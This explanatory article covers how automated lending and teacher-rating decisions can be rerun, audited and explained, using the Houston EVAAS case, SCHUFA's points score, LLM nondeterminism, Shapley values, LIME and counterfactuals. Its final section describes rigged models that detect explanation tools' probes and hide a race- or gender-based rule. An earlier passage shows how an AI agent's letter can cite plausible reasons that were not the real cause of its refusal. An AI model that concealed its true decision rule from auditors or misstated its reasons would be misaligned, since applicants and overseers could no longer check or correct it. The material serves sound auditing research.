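The lender finds only the override when it repeats the decision, because the other faults are in the software or the data and recur. Repeating the decision is still useful, because a different score would mean that the record is incomplete or the system is partly random. The auditor finds four of the five faults but misses the stray payment, because the auditor also relies on the bureau's file. If the auditor's score and decision both match the lender's, the lender reached the result that its stated procedure gives for the data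 it had, though the data may be false or the procedure bad.

### The Houston teachers' scores

In the 2011–12 school year, the school district in Houston, Texas, began rating its teachers partly with EVAAS, a statistical model licensed from the software company SAS. EVAAS is a "value-added" model, meant to measure how much a teacher adds to students' test results. It broadly compares the average improvement of a teacher's students with the state average for the same grade or course. Dividing the difference by its standard error (a measure of statistical uncertainty) gave an index, which the district sorted into five ratings, from "well above" (2 or more) to "well below" (less than −2).

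*Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, 2017) recounts that student performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal from 2012 to 2014. In 2012, the district made low value-added results a reason for not renewing a contract and aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. It fell well short, but 20% to 25% of teachers rated ineffective left in each of the three school years from 2011 to 2014. The teachers' union sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers, according to Education Week (2017).

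The teachers couldn't check their scores. Each teacher received a general description of the method and a list of linked students, showing how much of each student's teaching the district credited to that teacher. SAS treated the algorithms and software as trade secrets and withheld them even from the district, which did not audit the scores it received. The district conceded that no teacher could replicate a score. The teachers' expert witness tried and failed, despite having far more access to the code than a teacher would get.

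Correcting a mistake was also difficult, because each score depended on other people's results. Suppose there are only three teachers, whose students improve by 4, 5 and 9 points. The average is 6, so the teachers score −2, −1 and +3. If the 9 turns out to be a typing error for 3, the average falls to 4 and the scores become 0, +1 and −1. Correcting the third teacher's data therefore raises the other two teachers' scores.

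Because the comparison covered a whole state, one correction would presumably change most other scores very little. But even a tiny change could alter a rating, since a score of −2.01 counted as "well below" and −1.99 only as "below". The district told teachers that it couldn't recalculate one score on its own. It would have to pay for a new analysis of the entire district, which might change everyone else's reports. The court called this "house-of-cards fragility" and concluded that a teacher could not verify her own score without the data behind every teacher's score.

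The district had asked the court to reject all of the teachers' claims without a trial. On 4 May 2017, the court refused to do so for the most important one, that the district denied teachers due process. Due process is the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure before the state takes away someone's property, which here included the teachers' jobs. The court relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests. Their urine samples no longer existed, so they couldn't have them retested, and an appeals court had held that a description of the laboratory's methods was no substitute for retesting.

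The district objected that the constitution didn't entitle teachers to replicate their scores "down to the last decimal point". The court replied that an error of one hundredth of a point could change a teacher's rating. It did not order SAS to reveal its secrets. It held that if an agency's secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the agency has to give up the policy, but the company can keep its secret. This reasoning applies to public bodies, so it wouldn't directly help someone a private lender turns down.

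The teachers lost their other claims, including the claim that the scores had no rational connection with good teaching. One of their own experts had accepted that there was fairly good evidence that a teacher's score correlated with that teacher's effect on test results, and the court said the constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools". The court had defined an accurate score as one that SAS calculated correctly, by its own method and from the right data. It treated whether the score measured effectiveness as a separate question. A successful replication would have settled only whether the scores were accurate in this narrow sense.

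Daniel Santos, one of the nine teachers, had won awards for his teaching, but EVAAS rated him ineffective. Nobody outside SAS could tell whether the company had made a mistake in his score or had correctly calculated a poor measure of his work.

The case never went to trial. The district settled in October 2017 and agreed not to use the method, as American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* reported. It had ended its contract with SAS in 2016 but was still considering value-added models for future use. In a press release, the American Federation of Teachers, the national union, said the settlement effectively ended the firing of teachers over such scores in Houston, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standards.

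### A credit score that people can add up

SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, holds data on about 68 million people. In March 2026, it launched a score from 100 to 999 that adds up the points a person gets on each of twelve criteria. SCHUFA calls it the world's first completely transparent credit score.

The consumer guide *Neuerungen bei der Schufa* (Jäger, 2026) lists all twelve criteria, and SCHUFA's own pages give most of the steps in between. The last column covers the loan applicant as if she lived in Germany. She has had a bank contract for ten years, has no credit card, and has three instalment loans, all more than a year old and with less than three years left. The bureau has again put a stranger's debt on her file, this time a card bill that the stranger settled 18 months ago.

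| Criterion | Points | The applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | None: 264. Settled: 100, rising to 135 after one year and 152 after two | 135 |
| Oldest bank contract | Under three months: 0. Four years: 23. Ten years: 49. Twenty years: 69. None: 18 | 49 |
| Oldest credit card | Under six months: 0. Five years: 59. Ten years: 74. Fifteen years: 81. None: 24 | 24 |
| Time at current address | Under seven months: 0. From seven months: 6. Ten years: 63. Fifteen years: 75. Twenty years: 94 | 6 |
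| Newest credit line | Under one year: 0. Over two years, or none: 36 | 36 |
| Inquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards, past year | None: 117. One: 82. Two: 44. Three or more: 0 | 117 |
| Inquiries from outside banking, past year | None or one: 99. Two: 71. Three: 40. Four or more: 0 | 71 |
| New instalment loans, past year | None: 66. Three or more: 0 | 66 |
| Longest remaining term of any instalment loan | Up to three years, or no loan: 61. Over six years: 0 | 61 |
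| Credit status | Loan repaid: 19. No loan: 9. Loan open or badly ended: 0 | 0 |
| Mortgage or mortgage guarantee | Yes: 55. No: 0 | 0 |
| Identity check | Yes: 38. No: 0 | 38 |
| **Total** | **100 to 999** | **603** |

Readers can check even small details against the published rules. The applicant has lived at her address for exactly one year but still gets the 6 points given for seven months, because SCHUFA moves people up only once they are 31 days past the anniversary. The rules also match the advertised scale, since the twelve maximums add up to 999 and the minimums to 100.

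A score of 603 puts her in the class that Expatica, a guide for foreign residents, translates as "sufficient", which runs from 100 to 641 and means difficulty getting credit. Without the stranger's debt, she would have 264 points on the first line and a total of 732, which counts as "good". If she recomputes her score, she will get 603, as SCHUFA did. Unlike Houston's teachers, she also has a line-by-line calculation, and its first line shows that she lost 129 points over a default she knows nothing about.

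If the stranger's debt were still unpaid, she would have no score to recalculate, because SCHUFA would not calculate one. It would only tell companies that a default exists.

Complaints about the rule have continued since it was published. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by Germany's federation of consumer organisations, Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband, describes cases that reached local advice centres between March and May. The federation chose especially striking cases and warns that they can't show how common any problem is.

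Some people dropped a class or more when the new score was introduced, although their finances had not changed. One fell from a higher rating to "good", and another complained that their score rose under the old system and fell sharply under the new one a day later. The published points can't explain such a drop, because they cover only the new score. The old score had a reputation as a black box, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in October 2026 that people must get information about it if it endangers a contract (taz, *Urteil des Bundesgerichtshofs*, 2026).

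Other people complained about the scoring rule itself. A man with more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts scored 695, which is only "acceptable". That score may well be correct under the rule, since none of the twelve criteria covers savings. A 22-year-old objected to losing points for the short histories that are normal at that age. Several people resented losing points for moving house or switching to a cheaper provider. Recomputing these scores would confirm them but would not resolve the complaints.

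The complaints about data are more worrying. One man wanted SCHUFA to correct its record of how long he had lived at his address, a criterion worth up to 94 points. He reported that SCHUFA would do so only if he paid for an official certificate of residence, and that it didn't tell him where its own figure came from. Another man asked for a review, and SCHUFA told him only that his score was correct and that no change was possible. If SCHUFA meant that it had added up the points correctly, that probably wasn't what he had asked it to check.

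People also can't be sure that a company used the score they added up. According to Jäger, only about a quarter of SCHUFA's business customers were to use the new score at first, and half by the end of 2026, while banks would not adopt it before 2028. An investigation by the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung found that SCHUFA runs other models alongside the new score, including one for mortgages (Hesse, *Neuer Schufa-Score*, 2026). SCHUFA has rejected the charge that it is less transparent than it claims (Rhein-Zeitung, *Berechnung zu Kreditwürdigkeit*, 2026). Still, someone refused a mortgage could correctly compute a score that played no part in the bank's decision.

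### Why a language model can give two answers

Given identical inputs, a scorecard always gives the same answer, but a language model often doesn't. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every possible next token, and the software usually picks among the high-scoring ones partly at random. An operator can make the random choice repeatable by recording the seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, or can remove it by setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always takes the highest-scoring token. Even then, the text often differs between runs because of the way computers add numbers.

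Computers store most fractions and very large numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and adds 100 and four 0.4s. If it starts with 100, the first step gives 100.4, which it rounds back to 100. The same happens with the other three, so the total is 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 1.6, and then 101.6, which it rounds to 102.

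Suppose this sum is the model's score for the word "refuse", while "approve" scores 101. The agent approves the loan with the first order of addition and refuses it with the second. Real models add thousands of terms and keep more digits in their sums, so the differences are usually tiny, but they matter when two tokens have almost the same score. Once one token differs, the model continues from different text, and the two answers can become very different.

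The order of addition changes because a server processes requests from many users together in a batch. When the batch is large, each processing unit on the chip can compute whole sums. When it is small, some units would be idle, so the software may split each sum among several units and then add the subtotals. The applicant's result could therefore depend on how many other people were using the server at the time, which an ordinary decision record would not show.

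In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines, an American AI company, traced the problem to changes in batch size. They pointed out that the usual software for running language models gives identical results if it processes the identical batch twice, but the batch containing a user's request can vary from one run to the next. Many engineers had blamed the unpredictable order in which parallel processing units finish their work.

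In one test, Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". Both are true, so this first difference was harmless, but a lender can't count on differences in its model's answers being harmless.

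The researchers then rewrote three operations (normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention) so that the order of addition stayed the same whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers came out identical, but the change made the software slower. In a separate test with a much smaller model on one graphics processor, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first fixed-order version. An improved version took 42 seconds, about 60% longer than the standard.

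Later work has reduced the slowdown. The developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, built on the method the same month and reported an average slowdown of about 34%. *LLM-42*, a Microsoft research paper from January 2026, instead describes a system that generates text at normal speed, then rechecks the tokens with a fixed order of addition and redoes any that differ. Only requests that need a repeatable answer have to go through the check, so a lender could require it for loan decisions and leave it off for drafting emails.

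Results can still differ between machines when the order of addition is fixed. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Yuan and colleagues varied the batch size and the type and number of graphics processors. These changes made the accuracy of one small reasoning model vary by up to 9%, even though the model always chose the top-scoring token. The lender would therefore need to record the hardware too.

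An agent is even harder to rerun because the data it reads can change and its actions have real effects. If the lender reruns it a year later with live access, the agent may find a corrected bureau file and approve the loan, which would be little evidence about the original refusal. It may also send the applicant a second letter. The lender should instead give the agent the stored replies from each tool and disable its real actions. If the agent requests something it didn't request in the original run, there will be no stored reply, and the two runs can't be compared from that point on.

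When a decision can't be repeated exactly, the lender can run the case many times from the stored inputs and count the results. If 99 of 100 runs recommend refusal, chance probably had little to do with the outcome. If only 55 do, the applicant has good grounds to complain that the decision was close to a coin toss. Rerunning the case on an exactly repeatable system wouldn't reveal this, because it would return the same refusal all 100 times, even if one more user on the original server could have changed the result to an approval.

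### When the model is retired or secret

A lender that rents its model from another company may be unable to run it again. Providers regularly withdraw old versions, and some model names refer to whichever version is newest. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. That preserves the evidence, but it doesn't give a lender or a court the right to use it. A lender could ask for that right in its contract, or choose an open-weight model and store a copy with the software that runs it.

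Running the case on a successor model is a poor substitute for rerunning it on the original. Two equally good models can give the same person different decisions, so the new model's decision doesn't prove whether the old one worked properly.

Even if the model still exists, its provider may not let outsiders see it. The zero-knowledge proofs that Kroll and colleagues proposed for secret decision rules could help. The provider commits to the model's weights and attaches to each answer a proof that the answer came from those weights and the stated input. This also reveals whether the provider has swapped in a cheaper model.

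For large models, such proofs take a lot of computing. In *zkLLM*, Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) needed up to 15 minutes to prove a run of a model with 13 billion parameters, although the finished proof was under 200 kilobytes. The technique also uses whole-number arithmetic instead of floating-point numbers, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result. A provider that normally uses floating-point numbers would be proving a slightly different calculation, which could lead to a different decision in a close case.

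Another method takes less computation because it checks for a close match instead of requiring an exact proof. In *TOPLOC* (2025), Ong and colleagues had the provider store a compact fingerprint of the model's internal values, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. A checker with the same weights recomputes the values and accepts small differences from rounding, but not the larger ones caused by another model or an altered prompt. Because the checker needs the weights, this method would suit an auditor bound by confidentiality better than it would suit the applicant.

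SAS could in principle have used a zero-knowledge proof to show Houston's teachers that it had applied one fixed program to everybody, without revealing the program. The proof would have ruled out secret adjustments to individual scores, but not a mistyped test result or a student listed under the wrong teacher, which the court's definition of accuracy also covered.

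## Producing an explanation of a single decision

Running the decision again can confirm that the lender's system refuses the applicant, but she still won't know what counted against her. If the lender uses a model simple enough for people to follow, the calculation itself is the explanation. Otherwise, the lender needs a separate method to explain the decision.

### Using a model that people can read

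In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued for readable models for decisions that can seriously affect someone's life. An explanation of a black box is usually a simpler model that imitates it. The simpler model must misrepresent the black box in some cases, because a perfect imitation would make the black box unnecessary. The person who gets the explanation can't tell whether her case is one of them.

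An imitation can also match the original model's predictions while using different factors. Rudin's example is a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal record. Both correlate with race in the American data, so a simpler model that uses race could match most of the original's predictions. The explanation "You are high-risk because you are black" would then be false, because the original model didn't use race.

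Rudin also called it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, at least when the data consists of meaningful columns such as income and number of loans. American courts use COMPAS, a commercial score with more than 130 factors, to help decide on bail and parole. On data from one Florida county, three rules did about as well. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. An algorithm called CORELS found these rules by looking for the list that minimises

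share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ at 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Short models also reduce the chance of mistakes in the data. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three.

Rule lists and scorecards are the simplest readable models. A generalised additive model is more flexible because it replaces each weight with a curve:

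score = base + f₁(income) + f₂(open loans) + f₃(years at address) + f₄(missed payments)

The tenth year at an address can then count for less than the first. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) treats scorecards as a special case of this type, and SCHUFA's table of points also fits it. An explainable boosting machine, or EBM, learns the curves from past cases and can add tables for pairs of features that matter together. The result is still a sum, so it provides an exact explanation of each prediction, as *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) points out.

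### What readability costs in accuracy

Researchers often compare credit models by their AUC. This is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 methods on 14 loan datasets. Logistic regression, a common way to set a scorecard's weights, averaged 0.715. CatBoost, which adds up the results of many small decision trees, averaged 0.750. This gap is within the 3 to 5 points that *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites from a 2015 comparison of 41 methods.

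The best method, TabPFN-3, averaged 0.764. It is a tabular foundation model, a neural network trained in advance on a huge number of mostly artificial tables. A lender gives it a table of past loans and the new applicant's details, and it makes a prediction without further training. In September 2026, its developer, Prior Labs, reported in *TabPFN-3.5* that such models had overtaken boosted trees on standard benchmarks. Tuned neural networks of an older type still did best on large tables and on predicting later cases from earlier ones, as a lender must.

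Out of 1,000 pairs of borrowers, TabPFN-3 would correctly rank about 49 more than logistic regression. But it underestimated the overall default rate in all 14 datasets, by 1.4 percentage points on average, while logistic regression had almost no average error. A lender can correct for the underestimate with a separate calibration step.

Baesens and colleagues didn't test an EBM, so their benchmark is weak evidence about the best readable models. Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, tested one on 24 real datasets from credit, health and other fields. The EBM averaged 0.908, and LightGBM, another boosted-tree method, averaged 0.909. But the average EBM had about 2,300 table entries, which is a lot for an auditor to read. Models with fewer than 150 components averaged about 0.90. The applicant has less to read than the auditor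 because only a few of an EBM's entries apply to her.

Other comparisons have found a larger performance gap between readable models and black boxes. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box scored 0.917 and an additive model 0.900, which the paper treats as a reason to keep the black box and explain it separately. In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), which covers the allocation of donated kidneys, a system that settled 93.5% of cases with readable rules had an average decision cost 9.1% higher than that of XGBoost, a boosted-tree model, mostly because of the less certain cases. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared seven readable methods on 79 classification datasets and found no stable ranking, so a lender can't simply choose the one that ranks best overall.

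Some researchers now use a foundation model to build a more readable model. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) fits one linear rule to a whole dataset, then corrects it for each new person using similar past cases selected by a foundation model. Across 386 evaluations, the method scored 1.1 percentage points below that foundation model. The applicant would get a formula she could check by hand, but the next applicant's formula would have different weights. Neither formula would show why the foundation model selected certain past cases as similar.

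*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) makes each prediction a weighted average of past outcomes, which lowers accuracy by at most 0.2%. A lender could then show an auditor which past borrowers counted most in a refusal.

For lending, calling the trade-off between accuracy and readability a "myth" now looks too strong, though a good readable model seems to lose little accuracy. Benchmarks may overstate that loss because they compare methods on fixed data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models helped the team find faults in the data, and fixing those brought much larger gains. Rudin also proposes that anyone who introduces a black box should have to report how accurate the readable alternatives are, a rule that would suit lenders well.

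### Dividing the score among the inputs

An attribution gives each input a share of the difference between the applicant's result and that of a reference case. With the loan formula, each share is

contribution = weight × (applicant's value − reference value)

Eisenberg and colleagues use the same formula, with the average person in the training data as the reference. A lender could choose a different reference. The table compares the applicant, who scored 510, with a comfortably approved applicant who scored 690 and a barely approved one who scored 570.

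| Input | Applicant | Comfortably approved | Contribution | Barely approved | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 1 | 0 | −60 | 1 | 0 |
| Monthly income | 2,400 | 3,400 | −50 | 2,600 | −10 |
| Open loans | 3 | 1 | −40 | 1 | −40 |
| Years at address | 1 | 4 | −30 | 2 | −10 |
| **Total** | **510** | **690** | **−180** | **570** | **−60** |

Both sets of contributions are arithmetically correct. In the comparison with the comfortably approved applicant, the missed payment is the biggest reason for the lower score, and she would probably notice that it isn't hers. In the comparison with the barely approved applicant, it contributes nothing, because that person has a missed payment too. A letter based on this comparison would correctly state that she has too many loans but give her no hint of the error.

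Comparing a rejected applicant with someone who was barely approved is arguably the natural choice if she wants to know how she fell short. For spotting errors, a reference case with a clean record works better, because any black mark on her file will then show up as a negative number. The lender should therefore say whom it is comparing her with and list all her inputs, including those with a contribution of zero.

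An explanation that doesn't state a reference case still depends on one. The formula's own terms (+120 for income, −60 for loans, +10 for address and −60 for the missed payment) are contributions measured against someone with no income, no loans, no time at her address and no missed payments, and few real applicants look like that.

### Shapley values and LIME

Subtraction is enough when a model adds up separate terms, but in many models the effect of one input depends on another. Suppose the lender subtracts another 30 points from anyone with both a missed payment and at least three open loans. The applicant now scores 480, which is 210 points below the comfortably approved applicant, and it isn't obvious which of the two inputs the extra 30 points should be attributed to.

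One way to decide how much each input contributed is to start with the comfortably approved applicant and switch the inputs to the refused applicant's values one at a time. If the missed payment comes before the loans, it lowers the score by 60 points and the loans then lower it by 70. If the loans come first, they lower it by 40 and the missed payment then lowers it by 90. Averaging over all possible orders gives −75 for the missed payment and −55 for the loans. Income and address stay at −50 and −30, for a total of −210.

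These averages are Shapley values. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. The general formula for input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that doesn't include i. The term v(S) is the model's score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The second bracket is the effect of switching input i after the inputs in S have changed. The Shapley values always add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score.

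Exact calculation requires much more computation as the number of inputs grows. Four inputs have 16 possible sets, but 30 have more than a billion. SHAP, the best-known software for this, therefore works with a sample of the sets or uses shortcuts that depend on the type of model. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) finds that credit researchers increasingly combine SHAP with models made of many decision trees.

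Switching inputs one at a time can also produce mixtures that couldn't describe a real person. If a model uses both the number of loans and the total debt, some mixtures will have no loans but a debt of 20,000. The model still scores these mixtures, and those scores affect the explanation.

LIME creates many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to her real data. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, calls this linear model a surrogate. Its weights show how the score changes as each input changes near the applicant's own data. For the original loan formula, LIME should recover roughly the published weights. If a model's score jumps suddenly, the surrogate's weights can depend on how large a neighbourhood around her data the developer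 chooses.

A small programming mistake can reverse such an explanation. While developing the experiments for *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, the researchers found that the obvious way of reading LIME's output reversed the sign of every weight. A lender with the same bug could tell the applicant that her missed payment had helped her. The researchers added an automatic test that a lender could easily use too. It runs LIME on a model whose output is known to rise with one input and checks that this input's weight is positive.

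### Finding what would have changed the result

A counterfactual explanation states which changes to the inputs would have produced a different decision. For the applicant, each of these would have brought the score to exactly 550:

- an income of 3,200 instead of 2,400
- one open loan instead of three
- five years at her address instead of one

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving people statements like these because they don't require anyone to understand the model. To find one, software looks for an altered set of inputs, x′, that reaches a target score y′ while staying as close as possible to the person's real inputs, x:

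min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises missing the target, and the second penalises moving away from the person's actual situation. The software finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then increases λ and repeats the search until the score is close enough to the target. Starting the search from different random points can produce several counterfactuals.

The result depends heavily on how the software measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest

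d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of input k, the typical distance of people's values from the median. Dividing by it makes a change count for less if people vary a lot on that input. Adding up absolute differences also favours solutions that change only one or two inputs, which are easier to explain.

Suppose the median absolute deviations among the lender's applicants are 500 for income, one for loans and four for years at address. The income change then has a distance of 800/500 = 1.6, the loan change 2, and the address change 1. The software would show the applicant that she needed five years at her address, perhaps the least useful of the three explanations. If the deviation for years at address were two instead of four, the address change would have a distance of 2, and the software would show her the income change instead.

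The list omits the missed payment for two reasons unrelated to its importance. First, removing the missed payment brings her score to 570, and the formula looks for exactly 550. The lender should ask for a score of at least 550 instead. Second, the distance calculation divides the change in each input by that input's median absolute deviation, which is zero for missed payments if more than half of all applicants have none. A developer then has to replace the zero with another number, and the size of that number can determine whether the applicant is told about the missed payment.

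Wachter and colleagues ran into similar trouble with a small neural network they trained to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. They asked what changes would give each student an average predicted grade. With a simple distance measure, the answers included impossible values, such as an earlier grade average of −1.6 and a race of 0.3, when only 0 and 1 had a meaning. Restricting race to 0 or 1 and using the distance formula above gave sensible values, though the answers for the black students in the sample included changing their race to white.

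That result showed that the network's predictions for those students depended on race. But Wachter and colleagues warn that race may still have mattered even if a counterfactual doesn't mention it, because each counterfactual covers only some of the inputs the decision depends on. Likewise, the missed payment may have mattered even if a counterfactual doesn't mention it. For this reason, Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, consider counterfactuals an inefficient way to find errors in data.

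### A rationale written by a language model

A language model can explain a refusal in ordinary prose and answer follow-up questions. This is safest when the model has no part in the decision. The scorecard produces the result, ordinary software calculates the contributions, and the language model only puts them into words. The lender can then automatically check every number in the letter against the decision record. The letter can also include details that the scorecard never used, for example that the bureau matched the missed payment by surname and address alone.

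If the language model itself recommends the refusal, its rationale is harder to interpret. Text it writes before the recommendation can influence the outcome, because that text becomes part of the input for the words that follow. A reason it writes afterwards can't have influenced the recommendation. In both cases, the model may leave out something that mattered or give a reason that played no part.

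Suppose the lender's system prompt rules out anyone with a missed payment, and the agent refuses the applicant for that reason. When she asks why, the agent might cite her three loans and her short time at her address, because these are common reasons for refusing a loan. Its letter would then misstate the cause of the refusal.

Górski distinguishes between explaining how a system reached a result and justifying the result by legal and social standards, and argues that consumers need both. Language models are good at writing justifications. A lender should make clear which it is giving, because a good argument for refusing an applicant who already has three loans isn't evidence that the loans led to the refusal.

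### Tracing the calculation inside the model

Researchers can also look at what happens inside a neural network. The network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces lists of numbers called activations. Researchers compare activations across many inputs to try to find patterns that stand for something recognisable, such as a place or a debt. They then change a pattern and see whether the answer changes.

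For the loan agent, a researcher could run the model on the applicant's file and on a copy without the missed payment. If the model recommends refusal for the original and approval for the copy, the researcher can transfer activations from the copy's run into the original's, one location at a time. If a transfer changes the refusal to an approval, information about the missed payment affects the result at that location.

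In March 2025, Anthropic researchers used related methods to study how one of their models named the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found that a pattern representing Texas became active before the model answered Austin. When they replaced it with the pattern for California, the model answered Sacramento. The model had evidently worked out the state as an intermediate step, although neither the question nor the answer named it.

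Tracing could be valuable in lending. An attribution may show that an applicant's address lowered her score, but not whether the model used the address to estimate how settled she is or to guess her ethnicity. Tracing might show which.

Tracing a decision takes a lot of computation and labour. A model with 80 layers that reads a file of 5,000 tokens has 400,000 combinations of layer and token to test, and each test takes a separate run unless researchers use an approximation. Anthropic's researchers said in 2025 that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even a prompt of a few dozen words took a person hours to analyse. Tracing also requires access to the model's internals, which a lender that rents its model usually doesn't have. Tracing is therefore better suited to investigating a suspicious pattern of refusals than to explaining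 each refusal in a letter.

### Which method answers which question

| The question | Method | Answer for the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| How did the system calculate my score? | Readable model | 500 + 120 − 60 + 10 − 60 = 510 |
| Why did I score lower than this other person? | Attribution, such as Shapley values | Mainly the missed payment, compared with the applicant who scored 690 |
| How would small changes in my data affect the score? | LIME | About 20 points lower for each extra loan |
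| What would have got me the loan? | Counterfactual explanation | An income of 3,200, one loan, five years at her address, or no missed payment |
| Can someone put this into plain words? | Rationale from a language model | A letter about the missed payment, with its date and source |
| What did the model work out from my file along the way? | Tracing | Nothing hidden with the loan formula; possibly a guess about her ethnicity with a language model |

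A lender with a readable scorecard can easily answer all of these questions, and its letter should combine several of the answers. The most useful letter would list the applicant's inputs and their sources, show how much each input contributed to the result compared with someone with a clean record, and give a counterfactual for each input that could have changed the result by itself. A lender with a complex model can write the same kind of letter, but it first has to check whether the contributions are accurate.

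## Testing whether an explanation is true

A refused loan applicant can't tell from the lender's letter whether it gives the real reason. If she has three loans, "You have too many open loans" will sound right even if the lender's model refused her because of her postcode. An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the result, and plausible if people find it convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg warned researchers not to confuse the two, because asking people to rate an explanation measures only how plausible it is.

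A faithful explanation can sound absurd. If the lender turned the applicant down because nobody had removed an old cut-off, a faithful letter would have to include that reason. A faithful explanation can also repeat false information, such as the stranger's missed payment, because it only has to match what the system did.

The published loan formula leaves little to test. Testing is needed when a separate method explains a complex model or a language model explains itself.

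### Changing the inputs that an attribution names

If an attribution gives the missed payment the largest share, changing that input should move the score more than changing any other. In the version of the loan formula with an extra 30-point penalty for having both a missed payment and at least three loans, the applicant scores 480. The Shapley values divide the 210-point gap between her score and another applicant's 690 among the inputs. A tester can change her inputs to the other applicant's values one at a time and record how the score changes.

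| Input changed | Shapley value | Actual rise in score |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | −75 | 90 |
| Open loans | −55 | 70 |
| Monthly income | −50 | 50 |
| Years at address | −30 | 30 |

The attribution passes the test as a ranking, but two of the sizes don't match the test results. The Shapley values are still correct, because each one averages over every order in which the inputs could change, and the tester used only one order. So the lender shouldn't write "the missed payment lowered your score by 75 points", since removing it would raise her score by 90. A test is fair only if it checks what the explanation claims, and that sentence would claim more than the Shapley value supports.

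As with Shapley values, changing one input at a time can create a person who couldn't exist, and the model's score for such a case means little. Hooker and colleagues (2019) dealt with a similar problem in image recognition by deleting the pixels that each explanation method rated most important, retraining the network on the altered images and measuring how much accuracy fell. Several popular methods did no better than deleting pixels at random. But a retrained network is a different model, so this is better evidence of which pixels carried information than of which the original network used. A lender would do better to keep its model, change related inputs together, and compare the effect with that of changing randomly chosen inputs.

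### Comparing methods

Another check is to explain the same decision with several methods and see whether the explanations agree. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets, one of them a set of German loan applications. They measured whether two methods picked the same top features, ranked them in the same order, and agreed on whether each feature raised or lowered the prediction. The methods often disagreed. When the researchers showed people conflicting explanations, many chose by rule of thumb, such as picking the method they liked best.

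Some of this disagreement is harmless, because two attributions that use different reference cases can both be correct. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) showed that eight common methods all fit a simple function to the model, but differ in which cases they fit it to and how they measure the error. They also proved that no single method can be best for every choice of cases. A lender should therefore decide what to compare the applicant with before it picks a method. Running several methods and sending her the most convincing result would select an explanation for its plausibility.

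Agreement isn't proof either. Two methods can share a weakness, and LIME and SHAP do.

### Rigged explanations

Many of the altered copies that LIME and SHAP feed to a model don't look like real people. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues exploited this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). They built models with a detector that predicted whether each input was real or artificial. The models decided real cases by race or gender alone, but used a harmless feature for the artificial copies.

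Researchers tested whether a rigged model could fool the explanation methods LIME and SHAP, using records of 6,172 American defendants, 1,994 communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. In the loan data, the model judged real applicants by gender and artificial ones by how much of their income the repayments would take. Because the explanation methods mostly query artificial cases, they mostly described the harmless rule. SHAP was harder to fool than LIME, but the attack could also make SHAP give a lower rank to the feature that decided real cases.

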